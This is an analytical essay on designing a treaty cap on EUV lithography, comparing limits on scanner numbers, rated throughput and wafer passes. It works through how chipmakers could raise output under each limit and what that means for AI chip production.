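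Chipmakers might also use some of their slots under the cap for High-NA scanners. Many now prefer to get more from their existing machines because High-NA scanners cost so much more, according to *ASML plans to build at least 60 EUV machines this year* (Jacobs, 2026). A cap on the number of scanners would give them more reason to choose High-NA. The newest High-NA scanner exposes 175 wafers per hour, fewer than a 3800E, but ASML says customers have reported using one High-NA mask where they would otherwise need three EUV masks. On those layers, one High-NA scanner could do the work of a low-NA scanner running at 525 wafers per hour.

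### Tightening the rule

The most direct response is to allow a scanner to be replaced only by one with the same or a lower rating, so a scanner rated at 160 could be replaced only by one rated at 160 or less. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly restricted the models of centrifuge as well as their number. In the reference fleet, the replacement rule would remove the gain from faster machines, but output could still rise by 30%, to 83.9 million passes, through higher utilization and a higher achieved fraction.

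Replacements would be hard to supply, because ASML expects to sell its last 3600Ds in 2026, with perhaps one or two left for 2027. After that, the owner of a wrecked 3600D could replace it only with a used machine or with a newer model that ASML had slowed down. ASML could use software to limit the newer model to 160 wafers per hour, but a later software change could remove the limit. Inspectors would therefore need lasting control over the code in a machine whose owner has a strong reason to want it changed.

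Like-for-like replacement also achieves little unless the agreement freezes field upgrades, since a chipmaker could install a machine of the permitted speed and upgrade it the following month. Inspectors can look for signs of a hardware upgrade, such as a delivery of new modules, but a software upgrade requires no delivery and may take effect within hours.

Hardware upgrades can be hard to distinguish from repairs, because the parts that wear out are also the parts that make a scanner faster. Hummler, an engineer who led the development of ASML's EUV sources, credits a large increase in source power to a better droplet generator, a stronger drive laser, an improved collector and new plasma controls. Fabs routinely replace droplet generators and collectors. Collectors dim with use, so even a replacement of the same design makes the scanner faster. If the new collector also has a better design,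 replacing it is both a repair and an upgrade.

Inspectors could check the scanner's speed after each job instead of checking the part. The fab would expose a standard test wafer, and the scanner would pass if it ran no faster than its original rating. This would separate repairs from upgrades quite well, but someone would have to supervise the tests. If fabs still changed collectors six times a year, as in Hosler's forecast, a world fleet of 340 scanners would need about 2,000 tests a year after collector changes alone. A chipmaker could also slow the scanner down during the test so that it passed.

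A freeze would block improvements that have little to do with volume. ASML's upgrades can also make the printed layers line up more accurately, which reduces faulty chips, though a strict drafter might want to block this anyway because it means more good chips from the same number of passes. ASML says that the energy an EUV machine uses per wafer pass has fallen 57% since 2018 and that it aims for another 30–40% reduction over the next five to ten years. Some of this saving comes from faster exposure, so a freeze would give it up on existing machines.

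If the cap on the number of scanners shrank each year, regulators wouldn't need to inspect repairs. Chipmakers could replace and upgrade scanners as they liked, but they would have to retire machines to compensate. To cancel the 79% increase, the reference fleet would have to shrink from 100 scanners to 56, or by about 11% a year over five years. It would have to shrink to 47 if the owner moved to the NXE:3800F, and to 37 with the 1,000 W machine.

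To set such a schedule, negotiators would have to forecast technical progress years in advance. If ASML's fastest low-NA machine reaches 330 wafers per hour in 2030, its rating will have risen by about 9% a year from today's 230; if it reaches that speed in 2031, the rise will have been about 7% a year. A fleet renewed over several years would lag behind the newest model, and dose and utilization would change independently of the rating. Too slow a reduction would let output rise, while too fast a reduction would cut chip production unintentionally.

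A shrinking count would also treat chipmakers unequally. An owner of old, lightly used scanners could lose 44 out of 100 and make up the lost output, while a competitor whose scanners were already new and busy would lose close to 44% of its output. Both would be scrapping working machines, even though most lithography machines stay in service for decades. Because each remaining slot would become more valuable every year, the shrinking count would strengthen the incentive to replace and upgrade scanners, which it was meant to offset.

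### The case for counting anyway

A scanner cap may still be worth negotiating despite the many ways around it, because scanners are about as easy to count as any industrial machine. They are huge, and ASML, the only company that makes them, reports its sales every quarter. It sold 17 EUV systems in the third quarter of 2026 and expects to ship just four or five High-NA machines this year. The trade press could report where each of the first five High-NA machines was, and inspectors with shipment records could locate the whole fleet. An owner who hid a scanner would still need ASML's parts and engineers to keep it running.

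A scanner cap would also prevent a good deal of output growth, even with unlimited replacement. Adding this year's planned deliveries to the middle of Patel's estimate gives a world fleet of about 340 low-NA scanners at the end of 2026. Suppose that 190 of these are older machines averaging 135 wafers per hour, 85 run at 220, and this year's 65 average 210. If ASML builds all 195 scanners it plans for 2027 and 2028, at an average of 235 wafers per hour, output growth depends on whether they are added to the fleet or replace its oldest machines.

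| World fleet | Scanners | Total rated wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 340 | 58,000 |
| End of 2028, no cap | 535 | about 104,000 |
| End of 2028, capped at 340, with the 190 oldest replaced | 340 | 77,000 |

The cap would prevent about 27,000 of the 46,000 wafers per hour that the industry would otherwise add, or nearly 60% of the growth. (The comparison leaves out better resists and busier machines, which chipmakers would pursue with or without a cap, though a cap would make them try harder.)

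Replacing scanners also adds much less capacity once the oldest ones are gone. If ASML made another 110 machines in 2029, all of them NXE:3800Fs, they would add 28,600 wafers per hour without a cap, but only 4,400 if each had to replace a scanner rated at 220.

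## Does weighting scanners by rated throughput close the gap?

An agreement could stop chipmakers from gaining by replacing old scanners with faster ones if it counted each scanner in proportion to its speed. The capped quantity would be the sum of the rated throughputs of all scanners:

capped total = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

R is each scanner's rated throughput in wafers per hour. For the reference fleet, the total is 100 × 160 = 16,000. Under a cap at that level, the owner could keep its 100 scanners, replace them with 72 of the 220-wafer model, or eventually run 48 of the planned 330-wafer machines. Each fleet would perform about 64 million wafer passes a year if nothing else changed.

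Higher utilization and a higher achieved fraction could still raise output by 30%, as under like-for-like replacement. But like-for-like replacement made worn-out machines nearly impossible to replace, while a cap on rated throughput lets the owner buy any model if they retire enough old capacity to stay under the cap.

On the rough figures used earlier, a throughput cap would hold the world fleet at 58,000 wafers per hour at the end of 2028, against 77,000 under a cap on scanner count. Under the throughput cap, chipmakers would have to scrap about 285 of their 340 scanners to take delivery of all 195 that ASML plans for 2027 and 2028. They would buy far fewer, so both ASML and its customers would have good reason to want low throughput ratings.

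### What a rating is

ASML sets the ratings itself, and each one holds only under stated conditions. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3400B*, a product page, specifies at least 125 wafers per hour at a dose of 20 mJ/cm², with 96 exposures of a full 26 by 33 mm field on each wafer. The conditions have changed from model to model:

| Scanner | Rating (wafers per hour) | Dose (mJ/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B | 125 | 20 |
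| NXE:3400C | 170 | 20 |
| NXE:3400C | 135 | 30 |
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 30 |
| EXE:5000 (High-NA) | 185 | 20 |
| EXE:5000 (High-NA) | 110 | 50 |
| EXE:5200B (High-NA) | 175 | 50 |

A treaty that simply added up published ratings could count an older scanner for more than its faster successor. The NXE:3400C could count for 170 wafers per hour and the newer NXE:3600D for 160, although ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3600D* describes the newer machine as 15–20% more productive at the same dose. The High-NA models have the same problem. Tom's Hardware's *Intel installs industry's first commercial High-NA EUV lithography tool* gives 185 wafers per hour for the EXE:5000 at 20 mJ/cm², which is higher than its faster successor's rating at 50 mJ/cm². Malik, in *The Future Of EUV*, puts the EXE:5000 at 110, which is consistent with the 50 mJ/cm² that ASML now uses for High-NA ratings. If owners could choose among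 published figures, a ceiling of 16,000 wafers per hour would admit 94 NXE:3400Cs at the 170 rating and 118 at the lower one.

Customers check the ratings when they take delivery. In an acceptance test, the customer verifies under fab-like conditions that a new machine meets its contractual specifications, including throughput (van Gerven, *Intel completes acceptance testing of ASML’s EXE:5200B high-NA EUV scanner*, 2025). In the early years of EUV, payment could depend on such results. ASML booked the sale of two scanners after customers had shown that the machines could expose 500 wafers in 24 hours (Optics.org, *ASML: two EUV customers hit wafer milestone*, 2014).

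A scanner's rated throughput can also be higher than what it achieves in testing. *EUVL Exposure Tools for HVM* (Fomenkov, 2016), a set of ASML slides, lists the NXE:3350B at 125 wafers per hour or more, but the best acceptance-test result it reports is 85. Inspectors should therefore use the test result instead of the specification.

Measured throughput also depends on the length of the test. Fomenkov reports that the earlier NXE:3300B exposed more than 1,000 wafers on its best days at customers' sites, but averaged 800 a day in a two-week trial at one site. ASML (2014) cautioned that a good day had to be repeated on other days and other machines. A short test is still the right one for a cap on rated throughput, because a long trial also measures breakdowns and waiting, which belong to availability and utilization.

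### One rating, many speeds

A fab prints different layers at different doses, so a single rating describes few of the wafers that a scanner really exposes. Fomenkov's slides include results for three photoresists, all printing lines 16 nm wide. One needed 40 mJ/cm², a newer formulation of the same type needed 25, and a different kind of resist from the supplier Inpria needed 18.5. The lines came out about equally smooth. With the simple timing model and the reference fleet's 127 fields per wafer, the three doses give these results:

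| Dose (mJ/cm²) | Wafers per hour | Achieved fraction | Passes per year, 100 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 112 | 0.70 | 75 million |
| 25 | 152 | 0.95 | 101 million |
| 18.5 | 168 | 1.05 | 113 million |

Every scanner in the table has a rating of 160. An owner that moved all its layers from the first resist to the third would gain nearly 50% without modifying a machine or using more of its allowance. A real fab could not do this for every layer. The Inpria resist needed 31 mJ/cm² when the lines shrank to 13 nm, and a resist that prints clean test lines may still cause too many defects in products. But the 30% assumed for the reference fleet, which includes only a modest fall in dose, is clearly not an upper limit.

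Replacing scanners can also still raise output if the standard test understates how much the new machine improves on the old one. In the timing model, doubling the source power raised the rating only from 160 to 193 but increased throughput on the fleet's own wafers from 96 to 152. A ceiling of 16,000 allows 82 of these machines, which would perform about 83 million passes a year, 29% more than the original 100.

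### Bigger masks

An industry agreement from September 2026 shows how conditions outside the scanner affect its speed. High-NA optics shrink the mask's pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so a standard 6-inch mask covers only half the usual field, 26 by 16.5 mm. Most laptop and phone chips fit in this 429 mm² area, but chipmakers have to print the largest AI processors, at about 800 mm², in two halves and stitch them together. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC, Samsung, and Intel shore up support with ASML* reports that stitching cuts the EXE:5200B's throughput from up to 175 wafers per hour to around 125.

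ASML and TSMC now want to move the industry to 12-inch masks, which would restore the full field. ASML (2026) aims for a pilot line by 2031 and readiness for advanced production by 2033. Intel and Samsung also back the change, but only TSMC attached a schedule to it (Joseph Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). Marco Pieters, ASML's chief technology officer, expects High-NA systems to become 40% more productive if the industry makes the change, according to TNW's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*. Going from 125 wafers per hour to 175 is a 40% gain, so his figure may reflect only the end of stitching.

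If a treaty had rated the machine at 175, the new masks would raise the real output of large AI chips by up to 40% with no change in the capped total. If it had rated the machine at 125, inspectors would have to re-rate every High-NA scanner that switched to the new format. They would have some sign of the switch, because Tom's Hardware expects that the scanners will need modification or redesign to hold the larger masks. But a modified scanner's rating could rise well before its output, which would not improve until mask makers and the suppliers of mask storage, cleaning and inspection equipment had changed their equipment too.

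The gain would be small at first. In a fleet with ten High-NA scanners, the difference between the two ratings is 500 wafers per hour, or 3% of the reference fleet's ceiling. But almost all of the gain would be in large chips such as AI accelerators, the product the agreement is most likely to be about.

### How much should a High-NA scanner count?

Stitching also explains why published figures for the EXE:5200B disagree. Van Gerven's 2025 article gives the acceptance criterion as 175 wafers per hour, but van Gerven reported in 2026 that the machine had reached 135 in acceptance testing. TrendForce's *ASML Advances High-NA EUV Toward HVM as 10 Systems Reportedly Go Live* (2026) lists 135 as the speed in "AB mode", presumably named for the two different halves of one chip, and gives AB speeds of 160, 175 and 180 for the next three models. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography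 tools examined* lists the same speeds for those models with stitching, and 190, 195 and 210 without it.

Negotiators would have at least four defensible weights to choose from:

| Basis for the weight | Weight of one EXE:5200B | Number allowed under 16,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Throughput with stitching | 135 | 118 |
| Throughput without stitching | 175 | 91 |
| Throughput converted to the low-NA test dose | about 240 | 66 |
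| Three low-NA passes replaced by one | 525 | 30 |

In the timing model, a low-NA scanner rated at 160 wafers per hour slows to 117 when the test wafer needs 50 mJ/cm². The High-NA EXE:5200B processes 175 at that dose, 1.5 times as many, so after conversion to a common dose it should count for 1.5 × 160 = 240. If it counted for only 175, an owner could swap 100 low-NA scanners for 91 High-NA ones without exceeding the cap and perform 36% more passes at 50 mJ/cm².

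The weight of 525 is probably too high for most uses. It holds only for layers on which one High-NA exposure replaces three low-NA exposures, as Malik says Intel has found. Patel and colleagues calculated in 2023 that a single High-NA exposure would cost more than two low-NA exposures of the same layer, even at the 1.4 nm node. Scanner prices dominate these costs, and a High-NA machine costs roughly $400 million, about twice as much as an NXE:3800E. If their model is right, one High-NA scanner does less work than two 3800Es, which together count for 440. A weight of 240 is a better starting point for a cap on throughput, because it compares machines on the same task and doesn't depend on how a particular fab designs its layers.

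### How chipmakers could lower the number

ASML's ratings are minimums, but a cap needs a maximum. The buyer wants a guarantee that the machine will process at least 160 or 220 wafers per hour. The listing for Hummler's conference talk *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (2024) describes the NXE:3800E as operating at 220 wafers per hour "and above".

Under a cap, a chipmaker could ask ASML to sell it an NXE:3800E with a guarantee of 160. The contract would be true, since a machine that can do 220 certainly does at least 160. One hundred such machines would fit under the ceiling of 16,000 and perform 88.5 million passes a year, as many as under a cap that ignored speed altogether. ASML would gain from the arrangement too. It could sell 100 machines where an honest rating would allow 72, and at $180 million each the extra 28 are worth about $5 billion. (Fishing-boat owners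 have under-declared their engines for similar reasons.)

A software limit is harder to spot, because the machine really does run at 160 wafers per hour until someone lifts the limit. Its owner could leave the agreement and raise throughput by 37.5% almost overnight, whereas a country that had to order new scanners would wait months or years for them.

An owner could disguise the limit as an ordinary setting. EUV sources hold some power in reserve to keep the dose even, and an owner could leave this reserve larger than necessary on the day of the test and reduce it afterwards. Fomenkov gives a reserve of about 20% for the NXE:3350B's settings in 2016, and 10% for a development source. Cutting the reserve from 20% to 10% makes 12.5% more light available, which in the timing model means about 9% more wafers at the reference fleet's dose.

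A fab could also lower a scanner's rating by choosing when to test it. The mirror that collects the light loses about 15% of its reflectivity before a fab replaces it, if Hosler's assumptions still hold. A scanner that processes 160 wafers per hour with a fresh mirror would process only 146 on the day before the mirror is replaced. If every scanner were tested at that point, the ceiling would allow 109 of them.

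The simplest method is to register upgrades late. Suppose an owner upgrades 82 NXE:3800Es from their registered 195 wafers per hour to 220. If it takes six months to report the work, it gains about 4 million passes, or 6% of a year's output. ASML develops upgrades continually. For its High-NA machines, UDN's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機* lists source power, faster handling of wafers and masks, and packages that remove wasted time. If a new upgrade came every year and each was reported six months late, the registered total would keep falling behind the real one.

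### Independent ratings

Inspectors, rather than ASML and its customers, could rate the scanners. They could attend each scanner's acceptance test, which has to take place anyway, and record how fast it can run instead of whether it passes. They should test it at several doses. Fifty wafers at each of three doses would take the scanner in the timing model about an hour, plus setup.

Several doses reveal what kind of machine it is. ASML's two ratings for the NXE:3400C already permit a rough analysis. At 170 wafers per hour a wafer takes 21.2 seconds, and at 135 it takes 26.7. The extra 10 mJ/cm² therefore costs 5.5 seconds, which implies that 16.5 of the 26.7 seconds go on exposure and about 10 on everything else. At 50 mJ/cm² the machine should manage about 96 wafers per hour. (This treats both ratings as exact and assumes that the stages are not at top speed at 20 mJ/cm².)

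Inspectors could use such measurements to stop owners from choosing scanners that are slow in the test but fast in the fab. The table compares the timing model's basic scanner with two improved versions, one with twice the source power and one with half the fixed overhead. All three expose 96 fields.

| Wafers per hour at | Basic scanner | Double power | Half the overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mJ/cm² | 193 | 193 | 264 |
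| 30 mJ/cm² | 160 | 193 | 206 |
| 60 mJ/cm² | 103 | 160 | 120 |
| Largest gain over the basic scanner | – | 55% | 37% |
| Number allowed, rated at 30 mJ/cm² | 100 | 82 | 77 |
| Number allowed, rated by largest gain | 100 | 64 | 73 |

Rating each machine by its largest gain at any dose would allow only 64 of the brighter scanners. On the reference fleet's wafers, they would perform about 65 million passes, almost exactly as many as the original fleet, which closes the 29% loophole. However, the rating would also count speed that some owners cannot use. A fab that exposed everything at 15 mJ/cm² would have to give up 36 of its 100 scanners to switch to the brighter model, and each of the 64 new scanners would process no more wafers than an old one.

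Automatic re-rating would deal with late registration if the new rating applied from the day ASML delivered an upgrade or released the software, whatever the fab had declared. Inspectors would have to rate each machine as if its collector were new. The rule would also strongly discourage upgrades, because the owner of the 82 scanners would have to retire ten of them to upgrade the rest from 195 to 220. Many owners would decline, and ASML would lose much of its business upgrading earlier models, so inspectors could not count on either party to volunteer information about borderline cases.

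To keep software limits from lowering a machine's rating, the treaty could rate each machine at the highest setting its hardware allows. That setting is hard to define. In 2016, according to Fomenkov, ASML's sources ran at 80 watts at customers' sites, 125 watts was qualified for use, and a development source ran at 210 watts. Engineers needed years to find out what the hardware could do, and nobody could have determined it by inspecting the machine at delivery. Patel and colleagues warn that higher power may also wear out optics and masks sooner, so the highest setting depends on how much damage the owner will accept.

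A workable version would rate scanners by configuration. Every scanner with a given set of modules would be rated at the highest throughput that any scanner with those modules had achieved, at ASML or in any fab. A private deal for a lower nameplate figure or a software limit would then not reduce a scanner's rating, as long as an unrestricted machine of the same type existed. ASML could still build a version for capped customers with a trivial difference in hardware, and inspectors would need engineers skilled enough to recognise it.

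None of this accounts for the resist, the layout or the idle hours. Inspectors could correct the ratings for the doses and fields each fab actually uses and the hours its scanners work, but they would need the fab's exposure records. Those records also contain the number of wafers exposed, so inspectors would have little reason to estimate it from ratings.

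## What would a cap on wafer passes stop, and what would it let through?

An agreement could instead cap wafer passes directly. For the reference fleet, the ceiling would be 64.3 million passes a year, whatever machines, resists or working hours the owner chose. The owner would still decide how many passes to give each wafer and which chips to print.

### What counts as a pass

ASML already reports the energy its machines use "per wafer pass", which a summary of the *ASML Holding NV 2021 Annual Report* calls an "exposed wafer pass". This measure affects the long-term pay of ASML's top managers, according to ASML's *TCFD Report* on climate risks.

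A treaty could borrow ASML's term "wafer pass" but not its method of measurement. ASML (2025) bases wafer passes on a machine's throughput in its acceptance test, not on a count of the wafers that customers expose. For the NXE:3800E, 1.26 MW divided by 230 wafers per hour gives 5.5 kWh per pass. The result also depends heavily on how the test went. The High-NA EXE:5000A processed only 53 wafers per hour when ASML measured it, which put its energy use above 25 kWh per pass. At 110 wafers per hour, the full throughput that ASML gives for the machine, the same power would have given about 12.5 kWh per pass.

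The running totals from ASML that Chen used are real counts. Treaty drafters would need to know what such totals include and to settle cases that rarely arise in an acceptance test. They could settle most of these cases by counting, for each coat of resist on a wafer, how many times a scanner exposes the most heavily exposed spot, ignoring narrow seams between fields.

| Case | What happens | Passes |
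|---|---|---|
| Ordinary layer | The scanner covers the wafer once with one mask | 1 |
| Double patterning | The fab prints part of the pattern, etches it, coats the wafer again and prints the rest | 2 |
| Rework | The fab finds a fault after developing, strips the resist and prints the layer again | 1 extra |
| Test or research wafer | The scanner exposes a wafer that will never become chips for sale | 1 per exposure |
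| Partly exposed wafer | The scanner exposes only some of the fields | 1 |
| Stitched High-NA chip | Two masks print neighbouring halves of a chip in the same coat | 1 |

It is simpler to count every pass than to exempt rework, which is reprinting a layer after a mistake. Chipmakers would ask for an exemption because rework adds no chips. But a scanner does the same thing whether it is printing a layer for the first time or the second, so inspectors would have to follow individual wafers to know which passes to exempt. If every pass counts, the owner also benefits slightly from making fewer mistakes. A fab that cuts its rework rate from 2% of layers to 1% can print about 1% more new layers under the same cap.

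Test wafers matter more. The reference fleet's 64.3 million passes include only production wafers. In the earlier breakdown of one scanner's year, engineers used the machine for 700 hours and production ran for 6,000, so test wafers could raise the count by as much as 12%. If negotiators included test wafers when they set the ceiling but then exempted them from the cap, the owner could use the test wafers' share of the ceiling for products. To prevent this, the baseline and the cap have to treat test wafers the same way.

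Partly exposed wafers should count as whole ones. If they counted for nothing, a fab could keep a wafer out of the total by leaving one field blank. Counting by area would be fairer, but inspectors would need to know the layout of every exposure. The definition should also specify today's standard 300 mm wafer, since a pass over a larger one would print more chips.

### The reference fleet under the cap

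None of the three changes that raised output under a cap on scanners can raise the number of passes above the cap on passes. A faster or busier fleet reaches that cap earlier in the year.

| Fleet | Passes it could perform in a year | Day on which it reaches 64.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 64.3 million | 365 |
| Utilization of 0.95 | 71.9 million | 327 |
| Achieved fraction of 0.70 | 75.1 million | 313 |
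| 220-wafer machines | 88.5 million | 265 |
| All three changes | 115.3 million | 204 |

This does away with most of the work that the other two caps created. Inspectors would not need to rate scanners, test them after repairs, or decide whether a new collector is an upgrade. A private agreement to understate a machine's speed would gain nothing. (Under-reporting the passes themselves would, but that is cheating.)

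However, the cap lets the owner hold spare capacity. A chipmaker with the fleet in the last row could meet its limit with 56 scanners and keep the other 44 idle. If its government left the agreement, the chipmaker could raise output by 79% without ordering more scanners. Idle scanners are expensive, so a company would not usually buy them for this purpose, but a government might pay it to.

### More wafers from the same passes

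The best documented cut in EUV passes per wafer comes from TSMC's 3 nm generation. The first version, N3B, had about 25 EUV layers, and N3E, the cheaper version that most customers adopted, has 19 (Patel and Ahmad, 2022, *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*). With 64.3 million passes a year, the reference fleet could finish 2.57 million wafers if it printed only N3B, or 3.38 million (32% more) if it printed only N3E.

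These layer counts are less firmly established than their wide use suggests. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, gives the same two figures as upper limits, but credits them to SemiAnalysis and the investment bank China Renaissance, so his article does not independently confirm them. Patel and Ahmad quote TSMC as saying only that three critical layers went from double to single EUV patterning, which would save three passes, not six. Their own list has six changed layers: the contacts, three layers of metal wiring and two layers of connections between them. Six fits the drop from 25 to 19 if the 25 already counts both exposures of each double-patterned layer. If it counts those layers only once, N3B needed about 31 passes and the saving was larger.

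AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* gives up to 14 EUV layers for the older 5 nm process, N5. This agrees with Patel and Ahmad's remark that N3B had almost twice as many as N5. The evidence for the newest process, N2, is hearsay. A member posting as Doug S in the forum thread *Leading Edge Foundry Node advances (TSMC, Samsung Foundry, Intel)* mentions seeing claims that TSMC kept the number close to N3's. A treaty would need the actual figures from the chipmakers.

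More wafers do not mean proportionally more chips, because N3E fits less onto each one. TSMC advertises 1.7 times N5's logic density for N3B and 1.6 times for N3E. SRAM, the fast memory built into processors, shrank by 5% in N3B and not at all in N3E. Dividing density by passes shows what each process gets out of the cap:

| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Wafers from 64.3 million passes | Logic per pass (N5 = 1) | SRAM per pass (N5 = 1) |
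|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 14 | 4.59 million | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| N3B | 25 | 2.57 million | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| N3E | 19 | 3.38 million | 1.18 | 0.74 |

The move from N3B to N3E therefore yields about 24% more logic per pass, not 32%. The table also shows that the newest process is not always the best use of a scarce pass. For SRAM, N5 is better than either 3 nm version. For a typical chip that mixes logic, SRAM and analog circuits, Patel and Ahmad put N3E's density at only 1.3 times N5's, which makes the two processes nearly equal per pass. They expected many companies to save money by making only the computing part of a product at 3 nm and packaging it with SRAM and analog parts made on an older process. Under a cap on passes, the same arrangement would also save passes. (The comparison ignores speed and power, in which N3E is clearly ahead.)

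### High-NA, immersion and etching

High-NA scanners also save passes. On some layers, one High-NA exposure can replace three low-NA exposures, but it is safer to assume that it generally replaces two. In a process like N3B, replacing six double exposures with six High-NA exposures would cut the passes per wafer from 25 to 19 without reducing density. If the 25 passes instead included four layers that each needed three low-NA exposures, High-NA would cut the total to 17, and the fab could finish 47% more wafers with the same number of passes.

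A cap on passes would also lead chipmakers short of passes to move to High-NA sooner than costs alone would justify. In Patel and colleagues' model, two low-NA exposures cost less than one High-NA exposure until about the 1 nm generation. They cost less because they are faster. Each prints features roughly twice as large as the final ones, so it needs a much lower dose. Under the cap, though, they would use two passes instead of one.

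This would take time because there are so few High-NA machines. If the ten running in mid-2026 all worked in full production at 135 wafers per hour, with the reference fleet's availability and utilization, and each of their passes replaced two, they would free about 9 million passes a year. That is roughly 5% of the world total implied by Patel's figures.

A chipmaker could get around the cap more quickly by using older lithography. According to a blog post from the chip-design software company Cadence, based on a TSMC paper, each EUV layer in TSMC's N5 process replaced at least four masks used for multiple patterning with deep ultraviolet light. The process has about 75 masks and would have needed over 100 without EUV. Under a cap, a chipmaker might switch some of these layers back to multiple patterning, but probably not all of them.

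Suppose the owner of the reference fleet used immersion scanners for three of N3E's 19 EUV layers, presumably those with the coarsest patterns. The fleet could then finish 4.02 million wafers a year, 19% more than before. At four immersion exposures per layer, each wafer would need 12 extra exposures, for a total of about 48 million a year. ASML's NXT:2150 immersion scanner reaches 310 wafers per hour in its acceptance test. At that speed, with the reference fleet's availability and utilization, about 23 scanners could handle the extra exposures. The fab would also need equipment for all the other steps on its extra wafers, and the added exposures would probably increase defects and lengthen production. Still, 23 machines is a modest number for a company like TSMC, since ASML sold 535 systems of all kinds in 2025.

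Deposition and etching can also stand in for an exposure. In one established method, the fab coats the sides of each printed line with a film and removes the original line, which leaves two thin lines where the scanner printed one. Some newer etch tools stretch printed features in one direction, bringing the ends of neighbouring lines closer together than a single exposure can. This sometimes makes a second exposure unnecessary. Suppose the fab saved another two passes per wafer with such steps:

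| Process | EUV passes per wafer | Finished wafers | Growth since N3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| N3B | 25 | 2.57 million | – |
| N3E | 19 | 3.38 million | 32% |
| N3E with three layers moved to immersion | 16 | 4.02 million | 56% |
| The same, with two more exposures replaced by etching | 14 | 4.59 million | 79% |

The last two rows are invented, but they give a sense of how hard the cap would be to escape. To get back the 79% growth that the scanner cap allowed, the owner would have to eliminate 11 of 25 exposures. That would take years of process development. It would also mean redesigning chips, because circuit designs for N3B do not work on N3E, as Patel and Ahmad note. Buying faster scanners is easy by comparison. A chipmaker already using N3E would start from 19 passes, so it could make only the later savings.

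### More computing from the same wafers

A cap on wafer passes also wouldn't limit yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. If a fab raised its yield from 60% to 75%, it would sell 25% more chips without another pass. New processes usually start with poor yields and improve, so a cap imposed early in a process's life would leave more room for growth than one imposed later. A TSMC vice president told Shilov's publication that N3E would also yield better than the original version, which would make up for at least part of its lower density.

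Small refinements add to this. TSMC's N3P process shrinks N3E's circuits slightly by adjusting how the scanners print them, which fits 4% more circuitry onto a chip with a mix of circuit types. If N3P needs no additional EUV layers, that gain requires no extra wafer passes under the cap.

Better chip design probably matters more than either, though its effect is hard to express per pass. Patel says Nvidia triples or quadruples the performance of its AI chips every two years. Some of that gain comes from using more silicon and memory, which take more passes. If a new generation performed three times as well but needed twice the passes, computing per pass would still rise by half. Software also improves, and no limit on lithography would affect that. By Patel's account, an Nvidia H100 chip can produce more text with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 than it could with the older and weaker GPT-4.

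A cap on wafer passes would limit most of the gain from advanced packaging. Nvidia's Vera Rubin combines two compute chips with eight stacks of memory, and Techzine's *TSMC* reports that TSMC wants to put ten large chips and twenty stacks into one package by 2028. Such a package would be far more powerful, but it would contain five times as many compute chips, and each would need its own share of EUV passes. Only the gain from connecting the chips more closely would fall outside the cap.

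### From phones to AI

A cap on total passes does not limit how many go to AI. If 300 scanners each perform 591,000 passes a year, as in Patel's calculation, the world total is about 177 million. At 2 million passes per gigawatt, that is enough for 89 gigawatts of AI chips a year if chipmakers made nothing else.

Present production is far below that. Patel estimates that data centres in the United States will add roughly 20 gigawatts in 2026. At his rate for Rubin chips, this would take about 40 million passes, or 23% of the total. The true share is uncertain, because most of the chips going into service this year are older designs and other countries are building data centres too. Sam Altman's goal of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which Patel also discusses, would take 104 million passes a year. OpenAI could reach that goal under a cap set at today's total if other buyers gave up enough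 of their passes.

Patel's doubt that much more capacity can move to AI is hard to reconcile with AI's 23% share, even though Nvidia is now the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix. Part of the explanation is that AI's share varies greatly between processes. Patel's interviewer cites his forecast that Nvidia will have over 70% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. AI at 3 nm could then grow by at most about 43% by displacing other products, and by less if rival AI chips already hold some of the remaining capacity. Phone chips are moving to 2 nm, which Patel says is suited only to mobile chips for now but will later be used for AI chips too. At that point, there would again be more capacity that could be reallocated to AI.

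Chipmakers would have good reason to move capacity from mobile chips to high-performance ones. According to Patel, TSMC earns higher margins on high-performance chips, and rising memory prices may already be cutting Apple's volumes. A cap would make both kinds of chip scarcer. TSMC's caution is the main factor working against this shift. Patel says TSMC prefers to give capacity to makers of ordinary server processors because it expects their demand to be steadier than demand for AI chips.

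So a cap at today's total would allow several more years of growth in AI chips, even if nobody reduced the number of passes per wafer. It would still lower the eventual limit considerably, since Patel's 700 scanners at the end of the decade could supply 200 gigawatts a year. But to guarantee that AI stayed at 20 gigawatts, negotiators would have to cap passes at 40 million, a cut of 77%. If AI companies then outbid everyone else, almost no leading-edge capacity would be left for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

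### Weighted passes

The simplest fix is to count a High-NA pass as more than one pass. With a weight of two, a fab that replaced six double exposures with six High-NA passes would still use 25 passes per wafer, so it could not finish any more wafers under the cap. But the right weight depends on how many exposures a High-NA pass replaces, which varies by layer. A fab that used one High-NA pass in place of three exposures on each of four layers would use only 21 passes per wafer and could finish 19% more wafers. A weight of three would remove that advantage, but it would also raise the first fab's count to 31 passes per wafer and cut its output by 19%, so that fab would keep using double patterning.

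Inspectors could apply one fixed weight easily, because they would need only each scanner's model and number of passes. A weight for each layer would be more accurate but would require them to judge how many low-NA exposures the fab would otherwise have used. The fab's engineers may not know that number if they designed the layer for High-NA from the start.

Weights also don't address immersion or etching. To cover those, the treaty could count every finished 3 nm wafer as 25 passes, however the fab made it, which would in effect cap wafers. Inspectors would have to count the wafers leaving the fab and use a physical test, such as measuring circuit density, to check which process made each one.

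### Separate quotas for logic and memory

AI chips need both logic and memory, so a tight quota on either would limit them. Patel's figures allow a rough split. If a 5 nm wafer takes 14 EUV passes, a gigawatt of Rubin chips needs about 1.18 million passes for logic and 0.82 million for DRAM. The table divides the same 177 million passes in different ways:

| Quota for logic | Quota for memory | Most AI chips possible |
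|---|---|---|
| No division | No division | 89 GW a year |
| 105 million | 72 million | 88 GW a year |
| 140 million | 37 million | 45 GW a year |
| 60 million | 117 million | 51 GW a year |

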